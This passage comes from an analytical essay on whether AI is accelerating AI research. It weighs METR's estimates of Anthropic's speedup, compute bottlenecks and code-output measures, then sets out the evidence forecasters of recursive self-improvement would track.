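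The second step assumes σ = 1, which is the point in dispute. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labor would only double the pace of research. If AI has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress without additional computing for experiments, a bottleneck that strict can't exist. If AI has only doubled the pace, the bottleneck is barely possible, but Anthropic would then have almost nothing more to gain from AI researchers until it got more chips. The same measured speedup could mean that much more progress is coming or that the company is close to its limit.

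Kwa (2026), also at METR, estimated the speedup from the amount of code merged instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the time coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and produce at most twice as much code. An 8-fold increase therefore means that the other work doesn't limit output so rigidly, and Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output.

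Others at METR disagree, and the conclusion holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. A commenter on Kwa's post describes testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones only about as often. When code is easy to produce, it is reasonable to write a lot that leads nowhere.

### Acceleration without a self-improving system

METR found a doubling but wrote in the same report that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. So Anthropic's research could accelerate without any of its systems coming close to meeting Yang's definition.

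In a hypothetical laboratory, people choose every research question, and Claude writes the code and runs the experiments overnight, so a project that used to take two months now takes two weeks. The people use what they learn to train a new model that is better at writing code, and the next project takes ten days. All three premises of the argument hold, at least for a while. But people decided what the new model would learn from and how, which rules out P3 and most of P2. Claude's own weights never changed, although a successor can count as the same system if it keeps the old abilities.

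The laboratory as a whole, including its staff, models and chips, does not meet A1, because A1 requires the system's knowledge to be in neural network weights and much of the laboratory's knowledge is in people's heads. The laboratory does improve itself, and better models make it better at improving. Human science has improved itself in a similar way for centuries, as scientists invented microscopes, statistics and computers and then used them to do more science.

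Bostrom's crossover, the point at which AI causes most of the progress, is a better way to describe how far such a laboratory has gone. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new one is 2, AI caused 0.8 of the new rate by METR's guess, or 40%. That would put Anthropic slightly short of the crossover. The calculation is crude because neither people nor AI would achieve their share alone.

Conversely, a small hospital model that kept teaching itself the staff's new guidelines could meet P1 to P3 without affecting the pace of AI research, and it would not count under any laboratory's safety policy.

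### What a forecaster should track

Evidence about when a system will meet the definition would come from long series of updates to a single system. The useful records are scores on old and new material after every update, the gain from each further round of self-generated training, and who picked the training method. Benchmark trends across different models provide little evidence about any of these, because a new model could outscore all earlier ones if its developers found better data.

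Arguments about recursive self-improvement depend more on how fast a system improves than on how it does so. A single doubling of the rate of progress could be either a one-time jump or the start of compounding growth. If METR repeated its study a year later and again found progress at about twice the old rate, AI would have given research a one-time but lasting boost, as a new programming language might. A rate of three or four times the old one would be evidence that the acceleration is compounding, provided it wasn't due to more computing power. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, so a yearly study might be too infrequent.

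The forecaster would also want to know how much computing each research advance requires, because a bottleneck should show up there first. If the AI workforce grows tenfold but advances don't come faster until new chips arrive, σ is low. The companies keep much of this evidence secret, and the public evidence comes late, because the research behind a released model is already months old when the model raises the trend on a benchmark.

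Both forecasters would consider it important if an AI system chose how to train its own successor, no one overruled the choice, and the successor was better at making the next such choice. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" to METR suggesting that fully autonomous contributions to the core of training could come soon.
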